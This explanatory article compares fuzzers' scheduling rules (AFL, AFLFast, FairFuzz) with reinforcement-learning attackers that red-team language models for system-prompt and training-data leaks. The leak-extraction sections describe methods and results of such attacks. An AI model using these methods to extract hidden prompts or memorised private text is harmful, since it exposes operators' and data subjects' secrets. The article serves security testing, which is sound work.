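# Do fuzzers' power schedules and seed selection carry over to RL red-teaming of language-model privacy leaks?

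## What do a fuzzer and a trained attacker each search for?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a tool, the fuzzer, repeatedly runs a program on generated inputs, many of them malformed, and saves the ones that make the program fail. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990 and lists Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the companies that fuzz their own products. Red-teaming is a similar kind of testing for language models, in which testers write prompts meant to draw out behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. Testers can also use reinforcement learning (RL) to train a second language model to write the prompts. In RL, a model tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to it. In red-teaming for privacy, the unwanted behaviour is disclosing hidden text, such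 as a passage from the training data or the operator's instructions.

A fuzzer and an attacker model can each try only a tiny fraction of their possible inputs, so each needs a rule for choosing what to try next. Fuzzing researchers have developed several such rules and tested them on real programs. Whether these rules help an attacker model depends on what each search does at every step and what it can observe.

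### The greybox loop

Manès and colleagues sort fuzzers by how much of the program they observe. A black-box fuzzer has only inputs and outputs to go on, while a white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic, which is slow. Greybox fuzzers settle for cheap, partial information, usually coverage: a record of which parts of the program an input has exercised. The standard example is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), by Michal Zalewski, whose successor is AFL++. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, set out the loop that AFL runs:

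1. Select a seed. A seed is an input that the fuzzer keeps as a starting point for new inputs. The tester supplies the first ones, and a seed selection rule decides which one the fuzzer uses next.
2. Assign energy, the number of new inputs to generate from this seed this time. The rule that sets it is the power schedule.
3. Mutate the seed that many times. AFL flips bits, does small sums on bytes, writes in boundary values, and deletes or inserts blocks.
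4. Run the program on each mutated input and record the coverage.
5. If the program crashes, save the input in a separate collection.
6. If it does not crash but the coverage is new, add the input to the queue as another seed. Otherwise discard it.

The loop then returns to step 1 and continues until someone stops it. The crash check in step 5 is the oracle, the test that decides whether an attempt has succeeded. Manès and colleagues allow an oracle to check for violations of any security rule, not just crashes, as long as the violation shows up when the program runs.

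Speed matters a great deal in fuzzing. *The afl-fuzz approach*, part of AFL++'s documentation, recommends more than 500 runs a second and tells users to expect most jobs to last days or weeks.

*Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, shows the value of step 6 with a toy example. A small function checks the first four characters of its input one after another and crashes only if they are "bad!". Starting from the seed "good", a fuzzer without coverage feedback generated 30,000 inputs and got at most one line past the check on the first letter. It generated "bo", which has the right first letter, but didn't keep it and went back to mutating "good". With coverage feedback and the same number of inputs, the fuzzer kept "bo", then "baof", then "bad4u", which is one character short of the crash. A fuzzer is very unlikely to guess all four characters at once, but storing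 each correct guess lets it work through them one at a time.

### How AFL measures coverage

AFL divides a program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with no branches inside them, and counts the transitions between blocks, called edges. At compile time, AFL gives each block a random number and inserts a few instructions at every branch point. When the program enters a block, those instructions shift the previous block's number by one bit, combine it with the current block's number, and add one to the byte at the resulting position in a 64 kB table. Because of the shift, going from A to B and going from B to A are counted at different positions.

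Counting edges can distinguish runs that look the same when only blocks are counted. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old description of AFL's internals that the AFL++ project still hosts, gives the example of two runs, one through blocks A, B, C, D, E and the other through A, B, D, C, E. Both runs visit the same blocks but follow different edges, and many security bugs involve an unexpected order of events. Two edges can share a byte in the table, though. Such collisions affect about 0.75% of edges in a program with 1,000 branches, 7% at 10,000 and 30% at 50,000.

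AFL also groups the hit counts in each byte roughly by powers of two, because otherwise every extra loop iteration would look like a discovery. The groups are 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127 and 128 or more. An input is new if it exercises an unseen edge (block transition) or moves a known edge into an unseen group. Going from one execution of an edge to two therefore counts as new, while going from 101 to 102, an example from Böhme and colleagues, does not. There are eight groups because each uses one bit of a single byte, and according to the documentation the number is partly an accident of implementation.

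More detailed guidance found more edges in a test that the AFL documentation reports on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files. In a single pass through the queue, guidance by blocks reached 1,130 edges, guidance by edges reached 2,070, and guidance by edges with grouped hit counts reached 2,597. Blind fuzzing, run for a comparable number of cycles, reached 265. The developer ran this experiment on only one program, but the most detailed guidance reached almost ten times as many edges as blind fuzzing.

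AFL can compress the whole table into a hash, a short identifier for the path an input took. A fuzzer can use these hashes to count how many generated inputs have exercised path i so far. Schedules that favour rare paths use this count, called the path frequency, or f(i). The count relies on the same input producing the same trace each time, and AFL++ reports a "stability" score for how consistently this happens. Most programs score 100%, and when the score falls far below that, AFL++ has trouble telling a mutation's real effect from noise.

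### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

In RL red-teaming, an attacker model writes prompts to test a target model. The attacker's policy is its probability distribution over possible prompts. A rollout consists of one prompt sampled from the policy, the target's response, and the reward.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, built an early trained attacker at DeepMind. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier scored each answer for offensiveness. The question writer was trained with that score as its reward. This required no access to the chatbot's internals, which outside testers usually lack.

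In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacker wrote a group of 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, or 1,536 rollouts per iteration. The target answered, and a judge model returned 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then calculated each prompt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the prompt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 prompts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. An all-or-nothing reward has this weakness wherever success is rare at the start, as it can easily be for leaks of private text.

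The last step changes the policy. Tava's algorithm, GRPO, borrows it from PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. PPO usually gets its advantages from a second learned function that predicts the reward, where GRPO uses the group average, but the update has the same core. Let r be the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the advantage. PPO adjusts the attacker's weights to increase the average of

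min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. When A is positive, raising the token's probability raises the objective, but with ε = 0.2 the gain stops once r passes 1.2. When A is negative, the objective favours lowering the probability, and that incentive stops at 0.8. So rewarded prompts become likelier in limited steps. The limit does real work: on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

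Many set-ups penalize the policy for drifting from the original language model, which keeps the prompts fluent and slows the loss of variety. PPO also allows an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy's choices spread out.

### Mode collapse

The basic objective does not reward variety. A policy that writes its single best prompt every time maximizes expected reward, and training tends to move the attacker toward such a policy. This is called mode collapse, in which the attacker converges on a few near-identical prompts or outcomes. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), a paper on more varied red-teaming, describes the extreme case, in which the attacker generates one high-reward prompt with high probability.

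Perez and colleagues found that their question-writing model drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time before RL. After RL with the weakest penalty they tried for drifting from the original model, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word.

Tava's measurements are more detailed. Against a fixed target, the share of prompts that succeeded on a separate set of requests rose from about 4% to 67% over 24 updates. Over the same period, the average distance between prompts written for the same request (measured with text embeddings, which place similar texts close together) fell to roughly half its starting value. In the last four iterations, 80 to 92% of the attacks began with the same four words. Retraining the target along the way delayed this narrowing but didn't prevent it. Tava made only one run per setting, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but *Learning to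 Attack and Defend* (2026) found much the same with another GRPO-trained attacker, which kept to a couple of framings and varied only the wording.

All three attackers searched for offensive or harmful replies. For a tester searching for private text, the damage from collapse depends on which text they are looking for.

### The two leaks

Training data extraction recovers training sequences that a model has memorised, meaning that its weights give them very high probability. A common test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training sequence and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly (a token is a word or part of a word). *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models may memorise between 0.1% and 10%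 of their training sequences. For a training set of a billion sequences, that would be between one million and 100 million possible secrets, though some memorised text may never come out under any prompt.

The oracle for this leak is more complicated than checking for a crash. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a match with a training text does not prove memorisation on its own, because a model asked to repeat a passage in its prompt will do so whether or not it trained on that passage. The problem is harder when testers cannot inspect the training set, so *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) accepts an output as extraction only if it is so long and so close to the suspected source that memorisation is by far the most likely explanation.

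System prompt extraction has a much smaller target. The system prompt is the hidden text in which a developer sets a model's role, its safety policies and the tools it may use. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts any unauthorised reconstruction of its protected parts as leakage, whether the match is exact, nearly exact or only in meaning. Such leaks are common. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) extracted a planted secret from 296 of 363 models. Each application has only one system prompt to recover, so a tester who recovers it is finished.

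*LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang et al., 2024) trains an attacker with PPO to extract both system prompts and training data, and defines both tasks as finding the prompt whose response is most similar to a given private text. But the two tasks reward different kinds of search. The hit rate is the share of queries whose response contains private text, including repeats, while the number of distinct leaks counts each recovered text once. An attacker that has collapsed to one effective prompt may be all a tester needs against a single system prompt. Against training data, the same attacker could have an excellent hit rate but keep recovering the same few passages. The case for borrowing methods that spread out a search is therefore much stronger for training data.

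### One trade-off and two questions

Every search with a limited budget has to divide its attempts between exploitation, which repeats or refines what has worked best so far, and exploration, which tries less-known options that might work better. Manès and colleagues treat this trade-off as fundamental to all fuzzer scheduling. A fuzzer divides its attempts through seed selection and energy, and an RL attacker does so through its policy. As the policy puts more probability on a few successful prompts, fewer rollouts are left to explore others, and in mode collapse there are almost none.

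Whether a fuzzer's answer to this conflict carries over to prompts depends on two questions, which can have different answers. The first concerns the scheduling rule. If a tester can sort attempts into kinds and count how often each kind has come up, does it pay to put more effort into the rare ones? The second is whether there is a signal worth counting to feed that rule. AFLFast, the extension of AFL by Böhme and colleagues, gives less energy to seeds whose paths many inputs have already exercised, and it can do so only because AFL's table supplies f(i). A language model has no ready-made table of this kind. It executes nearly the same instructions whatever the prompt, and an outside tester sees only the output text, which may change between queries even when the prompt does not.

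Some scheduling rules don't need coverage. Manès and colleagues report that Householder and Foote changed BFF, a black-box fuzzer, to prefer seeds and settings with more bugs per run. It used only the oracle's verdicts, and over five million runs of the video program ffmpeg it found 85% more unique crashes than when it chose uniformly. A rule that favours rare paths needs more information, because it has to distinguish between runs that find no bug.

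Keeping the questions apart also affects how to interpret an experiment. Suppose a tester groups a model's responses by topic, sends more prompts towards the rare topics, and recovers no more private text than before. Favouring rarity may be a poor rule for finding leaks, or topic may have little to do with whether a response contains memorised text, in which case the experiment didn't fairly test the rule. To tell which, the tester needs at least two comparisons, one that changes only the rule and one that changes only the grouping.

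## How do AFL and AFLFast decide where to spend their effort?

Before each round of mutation, AFL selects a seed and sets its energy. Both decisions depend mainly on the seed's own properties, such as its size and how fast the program runs on it. AFL does not consider how many inputs have already exercised the seed's path. AFLFast uses that count, f(i), in both decisions, but it mutates inputs in the same ways as AFL and keeps new seeds by the same rule. Comparing the two fuzzers is therefore a fairly clean test of scheduling, though AFLFast changes several parts of the schedule at once.

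### AFL's queue and its favourites

AFL keeps its seeds in a queue and takes them in the order it added them. It puts new seeds at the end and returns to the start after the last one, as Zalewski (2014) explained in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, a post to AFL's mailing list. One pass through the queue is called a cycle.

If AFL gave every seed an equal turn, it would spend much of its time on near-duplicates. The queue for a typical program grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 seeds, according to AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, and only 10 to 30% of them earned their place by exercising a new edge. The rest only changed how many times some known edge ran. So AFL periodically picks out a smaller set of favourites:

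1. For every edge seen so far, AFL looks for the cheapest seed that exercises it, meaning the one with the lowest product of running time and file size. That seed wins the edge.
2. AFL then goes through the edges one by one. When it comes to an edge that no favourite covers yet, it makes the edge's winner a favourite and ticks off every edge that this seed exercises.

The favourites together cover every known edge and usually make up a fifth to a tenth of the seeds in the queue. AFL keeps the other seeds but skips them most of the time. While any favourite has yet to be fuzzed, it skips 99% of non-favourites. Once all the favourites have been fuzzed, it skips 95% of the non-favourites it has fuzzed before and 75% of those it hasn't. In Chromium's copy of the AFL source code, the 99% rule also applies to favourites that have already been fuzzed, so AFL usually fuzzes a new favourite soon.

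This gives every known edge some attention, but AFL chooses the seed for each edge by its small size and speed, not by how rare its path is. A small, fast file that the program rejects immediately can therefore remain a favourite indefinitely, even after a million other inputs have been rejected in the same way.

### AFL's near-constant energy

The first time AFL fuzzes a seed, it normally runs a deterministic stage, a fixed series of small changes applied at every position in the file. The cost of this stage grows with the size of the file. After that come random mutations, and their number depends on a score that Böhme and colleagues write as α(i). In Chromium's copy of the code, the score starts at 100, and AFL multiplies it by four factors:

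- **Speed**, from 0.1 to 3. Seeds that run faster than average get more.
- **Coverage**, from 0.25 to 3. Seeds that exercise more edges than average get more.
- **Lateness**, 2 or 4 for a seed that AFL discovered late, until it has caught up with the others.
- **Depth**, from 1 to 5. A seed gets more if many generations of mutation separate it from the tester's original files.

AFL then caps the result. The code's comments present these factors as rules of thumb. The speed factor favors fast inputs because they take little compute to run, and the coverage factor rests on a "working theory" that seeds with more coverage make better targets. A comment in *american fuzzy lop++*, a later version of Zalewski's queue code, criticizes the speed factor, comparing it to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. A slow run may be slow because the input got deep into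 the program.

Of these factors, only the temporary bonus for lateness depends on how often AFL has already selected the seed. A seed gets about the same energy every time, unless AFL extends a round that is going well. That energy is high; Böhme and colleagues found that AFL often generated 80,000 inputs from one seed, which took about a minute, and they put the upper limit at roughly 160,000.

### Fuzzing as a Markov chain

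Böhme and colleagues model fuzzing as a Markov chain to work out how much of this effort is wasted. A Markov chain moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here each state is a path through the program, and the transition probability p_ij is the chance that mutating the seed for path i produces an input that exercises path j.

Suppose that the fuzzer has not yet found path j and keeps mutating seed i until it does. Call the expected number of tries E. With probability p_ij, the first try succeeds. Otherwise the fuzzer has used up one try and is back where it started. So

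E = p_ij · 1 + (1 − p_ij) · (1 + E), which gives E = 1/p_ij.

If one mutation in a thousand reaches the new path, finding it takes a thousand inputs on average. An ideal fuzzer would choose seeds with rare, undiscovered neighbouring paths that take few inputs to reach, and give each seed about 1/p_ij inputs, where p_ij is the probability that mutating a seed on path i produces an input on path j. No real fuzzer can do this, because nobody knows p_ij for an undiscovered path. A power schedule approximates this allocation reasonably well without needing p_ij.

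The model also describes where the inputs end up. In a chain like this, the share of time spent in each state settles in the long run to a fixed value, whatever the starting point. These shares are called the stationary distribution, and in fuzzing they are very uneven. Böhme and colleagues give the example of libpng, a library that reads PNG images. A mutated copy of a valid image might have a 90% chance of exercising the path that rejects invalid files, while for a mutated copy of an invalid image the chance might be 99.999%. One damaging mutation would then cut the chance of getting past the check from 10% to 0.001%. Because random changes break a valid file far more easily than they repair a broken one, most inputs will be on the rejection path after a few generations, even if the tester starts from excellent images.

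Böhme and colleagues found evidence of this when they ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names defined in a compiled program. Of the paths AFL discovered, 30% had received a single input each, and another 10% had received between 1,000 and 100,000 each.

To guarantee that the model has a stationary distribution, the paper assumes that mutating an input on an undiscovered path leads back to a known path exactly as often as the reverse. That can't generally be true if breaking a file is so much easier than repairing it, and it fails in the paper's own worked example. The flaw does little harm because AFLFast never computes the chain. It estimates how strongly the search drifts towards path i as f(i)/n, where n is the total number of inputs so far.

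### What constant energy costs

The worked example is a program like the one in The Fuzzing Book, which crashes only on the input "bad!". It has five paths, one for each number of correct characters at the start of the input, from zero to four (the crash). A mutation picks one of the four positions and one of 256 characters at random, and puts that character in that position. The chance of getting the next character right is therefore 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024, or 2^−10. Losing progress is much more likely. About a quarter of mutations to an input that starts with "b" destroy the "b", and about three quarters of mutations to one that starts with "bad" destroy one of those three letters.

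Guessing all four characters at once would take about 2^32 random inputs, or 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that keeps its partial successes needs four steps of 1,024 expected tries each, or 4,096 (2^12) in total. If every seed has a constant energy of 2^16, the fuzzer will usually find the next character early in each round but still generate all 65,536 inputs before moving to the new seed. Four rounds take 262,144 inputs (2^18), 64 times as many as it needed.

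Lowering the constant reduces that waste, but AFL still takes its seeds in queue order, however promising they are. Böhme and colleagues also work through a version with an energy of 512 and a good starting seed, "ball", which has two correct letters. AFL crashes the program in the eleventh round, after about 5,600 inputs. Around 45% of those inputs don't start with "b", and fewer than 5% start with "bad", the only stage one letter away from a crash. The "bad" seed got only two of the eleven rounds because AFL kept returning to seeds with one correct letter or none.

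### How AFLFast sets energy

Böhme and colleagues compared six power schedules. In the formulas, s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has selected seed i, μ is the average of f(i) over all discovered paths, β is a constant greater than 1, and M is an upper limit.

| Schedule | Energy p(i) |
|---|---|
| Exploit (AFL's original) | α(i) |
| Explore | α(i)/β |
| Linear | min( (α(i)/β) · s(i)/f(i), M ) |
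| Quadratic | min( (α(i)/β) · s(i)²/f(i), M ) |
| Cut-off exponential | 0 if f(i) > μ; otherwise min( (α(i)/β) · 2^s(i), M ) |
| FAST | min( (α(i)/β) · 2^s(i)/f(i), M ) |

AFLFast uses the FAST schedule, which divides the energy AFL would assign to a seed, α(i), by β, so that a new seed gets only a short trial. The factor 2^s(i) then doubles the energy each time the seed is chosen again, up to a maximum of M.

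Doubling makes sense when p_ij is unknown. Suppose a seed needs N tries to reach something new, and the fuzzer gives it 1 input, then 2, then 4, and so on. By the end of the round in which the seed succeeds, the fuzzer has generated fewer than 2N inputs from it. A constant energy has no such guarantee. If it is set high enough for hard paths, the fuzzer wastes thousands of inputs on easy ones.

Dividing by f(i) weights seeds by the rarity of their paths. Suppose the fuzzer has selected each of two seeds ten times, and α(i)/β is 100 for both. If 50 inputs have exercised the first seed's path, FAST gives that seed 100 × 1,024 / 50, or about 2,000 inputs. If 50,000 inputs have exercised the second seed's path, that seed gets 2. f(i) counts inputs generated from every seed, not only from seed i. A path that rejects invalid files therefore builds up a high f(i), because mutating any seed can produce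 an invalid file, and the path's own seed gets very little energy even if the fuzzer has rarely selected it.

A seed's mutations often follow the same path as the seed, which raises f(i) and slows the growth of the seed's energy. If a fixed share of a seed's mutations stay on its path and no other seed's mutations reach it, FAST's energy grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 per selection instead of 2. Under the linear schedule, the same assumptions make s(i) and f(i) grow at the same rate, so the energy levels off and the schedule is much closer to a constant one than it appears from its formula.

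The cut-off exponential schedule uses f(i) only to decide whether to skip a seed. It skips a seed while its path is more common than average, and otherwise doubles the seed's energy each time it is chosen. On the "bad!" program, with α(i)/β set to 1, the first seed gets 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 inputs, for a total of 1,023. This is about the number needed to find a word that starts with "b". The new seed then starts from 1, and the old one is skipped because its count is now above average. Repeating this for each letter takes about 4 × 2^10 = 2^12 inputs, the same as the theoretical figure. The example assumes that each letter turns up when expected. In a real run, 1,023 tries would find the next letter only about 63% of the time, so some letters would need another, larger round.

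None of the schedules takes crashes into account, so a seed gets no extra energy for having crashed the program. Böhme and colleagues left this out deliberately. They contrast AFLFast with earlier work by Woo and colleagues on black-box fuzzing, which set a seed's energy by whether it had exposed a crash before. They object that such a fuzzer is biased towards producing more crashes from errors it has already found. An attacker model rewarded for every successful extraction has the same bias.

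### Which seed comes next

AFLFast also changes seed selection. It favours seeds that it has selected least often (small s(i)) and, among those, seeds whose paths the fewest inputs have exercised (small f(i)). Favouring small s(i) gives each new seed an early trial, which soon shows whether the seed's path is rare. Favouring small f(i) makes sense if mutating an input on a rare path is a good way to find other rare paths. That is plausible for file formats, where a mutated copy of a valid image is much more likely to be valid than a mutated copy of a broken one.

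AFLFast applies these preferences at two points. When it picks the winner for an edge, it compares s(i) first, then f(i), and uses AFL's test of speed and size only to break ties. When it chooses which favourite to fuzz next, it takes the one with the smallest s(i), then the smallest f(i), whereas AFL takes the next one in the queue. The change in order has a limited effect by itself, because a fuzzer with the same favourites and the same schedule will have worked through the same seeds by the end of a cycle.

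### The binutils experiments

The main experiments used six programs from GNU binutils 2.26, a widely used set of tools for handling compiled programs. Böhme and colleagues ran each fuzzer eight times on each program, for 24 hours on nm and six hours on the other five. Every run used one processor core and started from an empty file. This is a hard test because a fuzzer has to build something resembling a compiled program before these tools do much with it.

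On nm, AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities, all now listed in the public register of security flaws as CVEs. AFL found six of them and took about seven times as long on average. AFLFast was 3.8 times faster on one vulnerability and 14.1 times faster on another, which took AFL more than 12 hours and AFLFast 52 minutes. AFL didn't find the other three in any of its eight 24-hour runs, while AFLFast found them after 3.9, 4.7 and 5.5 hours on average. AFLFast also found three less serious bugs in nm, two of them six to seven times faster than AFL, which missed the third.

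The crash counts differ even more. After six hours, AFLFast had found about ten times as many "unique crashes" as AFL on c++filt and about a hundred times as many on nm. On objdump, AFLFast had found 30 and AFL none. Neither fuzzer crashed readelf, size or strings. These counts are weaker evidence than the vulnerabilities, because AFL counts a crash as unique if it follows a new kind of path, so a single bug reachable by many paths is counted many times. A fuzzer designed to spread its inputs over more paths will get a higher count even if it finds no additional bugs.

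AFLFast spread its inputs more evenly across paths than AFL did. After ten minutes on nm, it had found about twice as many paths as AFL, with an average of 382 inputs per path against AFL's 1,288. In AFLFast, 10% of the paths had been exercised by only one input each, compared with 30% in AFL.

#### Comparing the schedules

Böhme and colleagues compared the schedules over 24 hours. FAST found the most unique crashes, closely followed by the cut-off exponential schedule. Both found about 50% more than the linear, quadratic and explore schedules, which had similar totals. AFL's original schedule found the fewest. The explore schedule led for the first few hours because it fuzzes each seed only briefly before moving to the next, but it had fallen behind by the end of the 24 hours.

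The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from favouring rare paths. The two best schedules both use path frequency, f(i), but they also double a seed's energy. The linear and quadratic schedules divide by f(i) just as FAST does, yet they performed only as well as the explore schedule, which doesn't use f(i). Separating the two effects would require testing a schedule that doubles a seed's energy without using f(i). The experiment does show that combining rapid growth with rarity weighting beats either constant energy or slower growth.

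#### Comparing the selection rules

The seed selection experiment turned the new way of choosing favourites and the new order of selection on and off separately, with the FAST schedule running throughout. Both changes use s(i) and f(i), so the experiment can't show which of the two counts matters more.

For about the first 12 hours, either change alone performed about as well as neither. By 24 hours, the new choice of favourites alone had a modest advantage, while the new order alone made no visible difference. With both changes, AFLFast found almost twice as many unique crashes as with the new favourites alone or with neither change. This is probably because taking seeds on rare paths first makes little difference when the favourites are simply the smallest and fastest files, but helps once the favourites include such seeds.

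#### How much of the gain came from low energy?

AFLFast also differs from AFL in a way unrelated to counting paths. It gives new seeds little energy and postpones the long deterministic stage until a seed has enough energy for it. AFL's developer, Zalewski, noticed this when he read the paper and the code. AFLFast went through its queue very quickly, so it fuzzed each new seed almost as soon as it found it.

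Zalewski then built a version of AFL, called FidgetyAFL, that simply spent 20 times less effort on a seed per turn. This is the explore schedule, and it needs no path counts. In his tests on four programs, reported by Böhme and colleagues, he measured roughly how many edges each fuzzer covered:

- On GNU patch, AFLFast beat the old AFL by 50%, and FidgetyAFL did about as well as AFLFast.
- On the compression library zlib, FidgetyAFL and AFLFast were again level, and AFLFast finished 20% ahead of the old AFL.
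- On the image library libjpeg-turbo, AFLFast led the old AFL by 15% after one hour and 5% after six. FidgetyAFL led it by 13% and 4%.
- On libpng, AFLFast was about 1% behind the old AFL. FidgetyAFL was about 10% ahead of both after an hour but slightly behind after six.

These tests were small, with only two or three runs per program and none longer than six hours, but they suggest that much of AFLFast's early advantage came from moving on quickly. Böhme and colleagues responded by running each fuzzer ten times for 24 hours on two more programs. To match the number of paths FidgetyAFL found in 24 hours, AFLFast needed 9 hours on the XML parser LibXML2 and 19.5 hours on the encryption library OpenSSL. AFLFast therefore kept an advantage in longer runs, though a small one on OpenSSL, and this experiment counted paths rather than bugs.

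AFL adopted the explore schedule in version 2.33b. Its successor, AFL++, offers all of AFLFast's schedules but now also uses explore by default. According to its release notes, a fix to the fast schedules left explore performing slightly better. Whether AFLFast has an advantage over newer fuzzers remains in doubt.

Path counts also cause a problem when testers run several fuzzers in parallel. The fuzzers exchange seeds but not counts, so when one imports a seed, its f(i) omits the inputs that the others have already sent down that path and is too low. According to AFL++'s documentation, AFLFast seems to perform poorly in this mode. A search that relies on such counts and divides its work among many machines would need to share the counts as well as its discoveries.

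#### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In a separate test, Team Codejitsu ran AFL and AFLFast on all 150 benchmark programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automatic security systems organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. The team had competed in the contest. On average, AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster than AFL. In one run, AFLFast found seven errors that AFL missed, and AFL found four that AFLFast missed.

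The team then built AFLFast into its contest system, which found the second-most bugs in the final. Böhme and colleagues call the team's test independent, although they also describe the team as their collaborators. The test is valuable mainly because it covered 150 programs, which is much better evidence of a general speed-up than a handful of tools from one package. The contest result is harder to interpret because the rest of the team's system also contributed to it.

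### Faster search, same reach

A schedule decides how often the fuzzer mutates each seed. The probability p_ij that a mutation of seed i reaches path j depends on how the fuzzer mutates, so it is the same for AFL and AFLFast, which mutate in exactly the same way. In Böhme and colleagues' terms, schedules improve a fuzzer's efficiency (the number of paths it explores per unit of time) but not its effectiveness (what it can eventually find). They expect AFL would have found the three vulnerabilities it missed in nm if it had run for longer than 24 hours.

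The argument assumes plenty of time, but testers work to a deadline. Someone with one day to test nm would have found those three vulnerabilities with AFLFast and missed them with AFL. Better scheduling won't help much, though, when mutation almost never produces the input that a bug requires.

The paper's comparison with KLEE shows where that happens. KLEE is a white-box tool that works out what an input must contain to follow a given path through a program. Böhme and colleagues gave KLEE and AFLFast an hour on each of the GNU Coreutils, a set of basic command-line programs. On an older version of the programs, AFLFast found five bugs that KLEE missed. On a recent version, AFLFast found eight new bugs and KLEE found one. But one bug in the older version appeared only if the file contained a specific sequence of eight bytes and the command included a particular option. KLEE found it in under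 ten minutes, while AFLFast could find it in two hours but not in one.

KLEE could also easily produce long options such as "--help", which AFLFast couldn't do without a dictionary, a list of words for the fuzzer to insert. A dictionary changes the mutations so that the fuzzer can add a whole word in one step instead of needing several lucky changes in a row. This raises p_ij for every path that depends on that word, which a power schedule cannot do.

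For an RL attacker, scheduling and reach are harder to separate, because each training update changes the policy that writes the prompts. If a tester increases the reward for rare outcomes, this changes both how many rollouts the attacker spends on them and which prompts it tends to write. It may learn to write prompts that it would almost never have produced before training, and may nearly stop writing others that it once produced easily. AFL keeps its old seeds in the queue and its mutations never change, so a bad schedule slows it down but doesn't put any input out of its reach.

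## Does favouring rare paths reliably help in software testing?

Favouring rare paths clearly helps on some programs and makes little difference on others. Böhme and colleagues tested AFLFast mainly on six tools from one package, with eight runs per program and an empty file as the starting seed. Later experiments varied those conditions, and other researchers built fuzzers that measure rarity differently or don't measure it at all. A fuzzer can count paths almost exactly with little computation. If rarity weighting brings only a small gain in fuzzing, there is little reason to expect a large one from prompts, where counting is harder.

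### Repeating the AFLFast comparison

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems with the experiments in every one. To see whether the problems mattered, they used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with AFLFast on five programs: nm, objdump and c++filt from binutils, and the image tools gif2png and FFmpeg. Their version of AFL already included some of AFLFast's ideas, so the two fuzzers were more alike than in the original AFLFast experiments.

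Chance alone can reverse the result when each fuzzer is run only once. On nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs while one AFLFast run found around 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. Nearly three fifths of the 32 papers seem to have compared single runs. Böhme and colleagues used eight runs but didn't report how much they varied.

Counting "unique crashes" is a bigger problem. Klees and colleagues applied every c++filt patch released since the tested version and noted which crashes each one stopped. AFL's rule had labelled 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, and nine patches fixed all of them. AFLFast found many more of these "unique" crashes than AFL, but in any given run it was only slightly more likely to find more bugs. This greatly weakens the evidence from the tenfold and hundredfold leads in crash counts that Böhme and colleagues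 reported for c++filt and nm. It doesn't affect the vulnerabilities they reported in nm, which they had sorted by hand.

Another common method groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them. It produces about 46 groups for a bug that AFL's rule would count 500 times, but it can also hide bugs. About 16% of the groups for one bug also contained crashes from another, and in five cases a tester who kept one crash per group would have thrown away the only evidence of a bug. A red-teamer's hit rate can likewise count the same leak many times.

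### FairFuzz: keeping what makes a seed rare

AFLFast gives more energy to a seed on a rare path, but it mutates that seed in the same way as any other. If an XML file reaches a rare part of the parser because it contains a certain keyword, a mutation is as likely to damage the keyword as to change the text after it. *FAIRFUZZ* (Lemieux and Sen, 2017) changed the mutations as well as the choice of seeds.

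FairFuzz counts how many inputs have exercised each edge, rather than each whole path. Its cutoff for rarity is the rarest edge's count, rounded up to a power of two, and it treats every edge at or below that cutoff as rare. If 17 inputs have exercised the rarest edge, the cutoff is 32. Lemieux and Sen considered using the five rarest edges instead, but that rule could treat an edge exercised by 15,000 inputs as being as rare as one exercised by 20. After an ordinary first round on the tester's files, FairFuzz fuzzes only seeds that exercise a rare edge, and targets the rarest edge on each seed's path.

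At each position in the seed, it then tries changing the byte, deleting it and inserting another one, and checks after each change whether the program still reaches the target edge. A "branch mask" records which kinds of change are safe at each position, and later mutations make only those changes.

Lemieux and Sen measured the mask's effect by mutating each seed without it and then with it. The share of randomly mutated inputs that reached the target edge rose from 6.6% to 31.8% on the XML tool xmllint and from 14.9% to 57.7% on readelf. Across six programs, the share rose roughly three- to tenfold. FairFuzz therefore raises the chance (p_ij) of reaching paths beyond the rare edge, which AFLFast's schedule can't do.

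Lemieux and Sen ran FairFuzz 20 times for 24 hours on each of nine programs, against AFL, FidgetyAFL and a newer version of AFLFast that used the cut-off exponential schedule. FairFuzz gained coverage noticeably faster on five programs. After 24 hours, though, only three programs had a clear leader. FairFuzz led on xmllint and the network tool tcpdump, and AFLFast led on c++filt.

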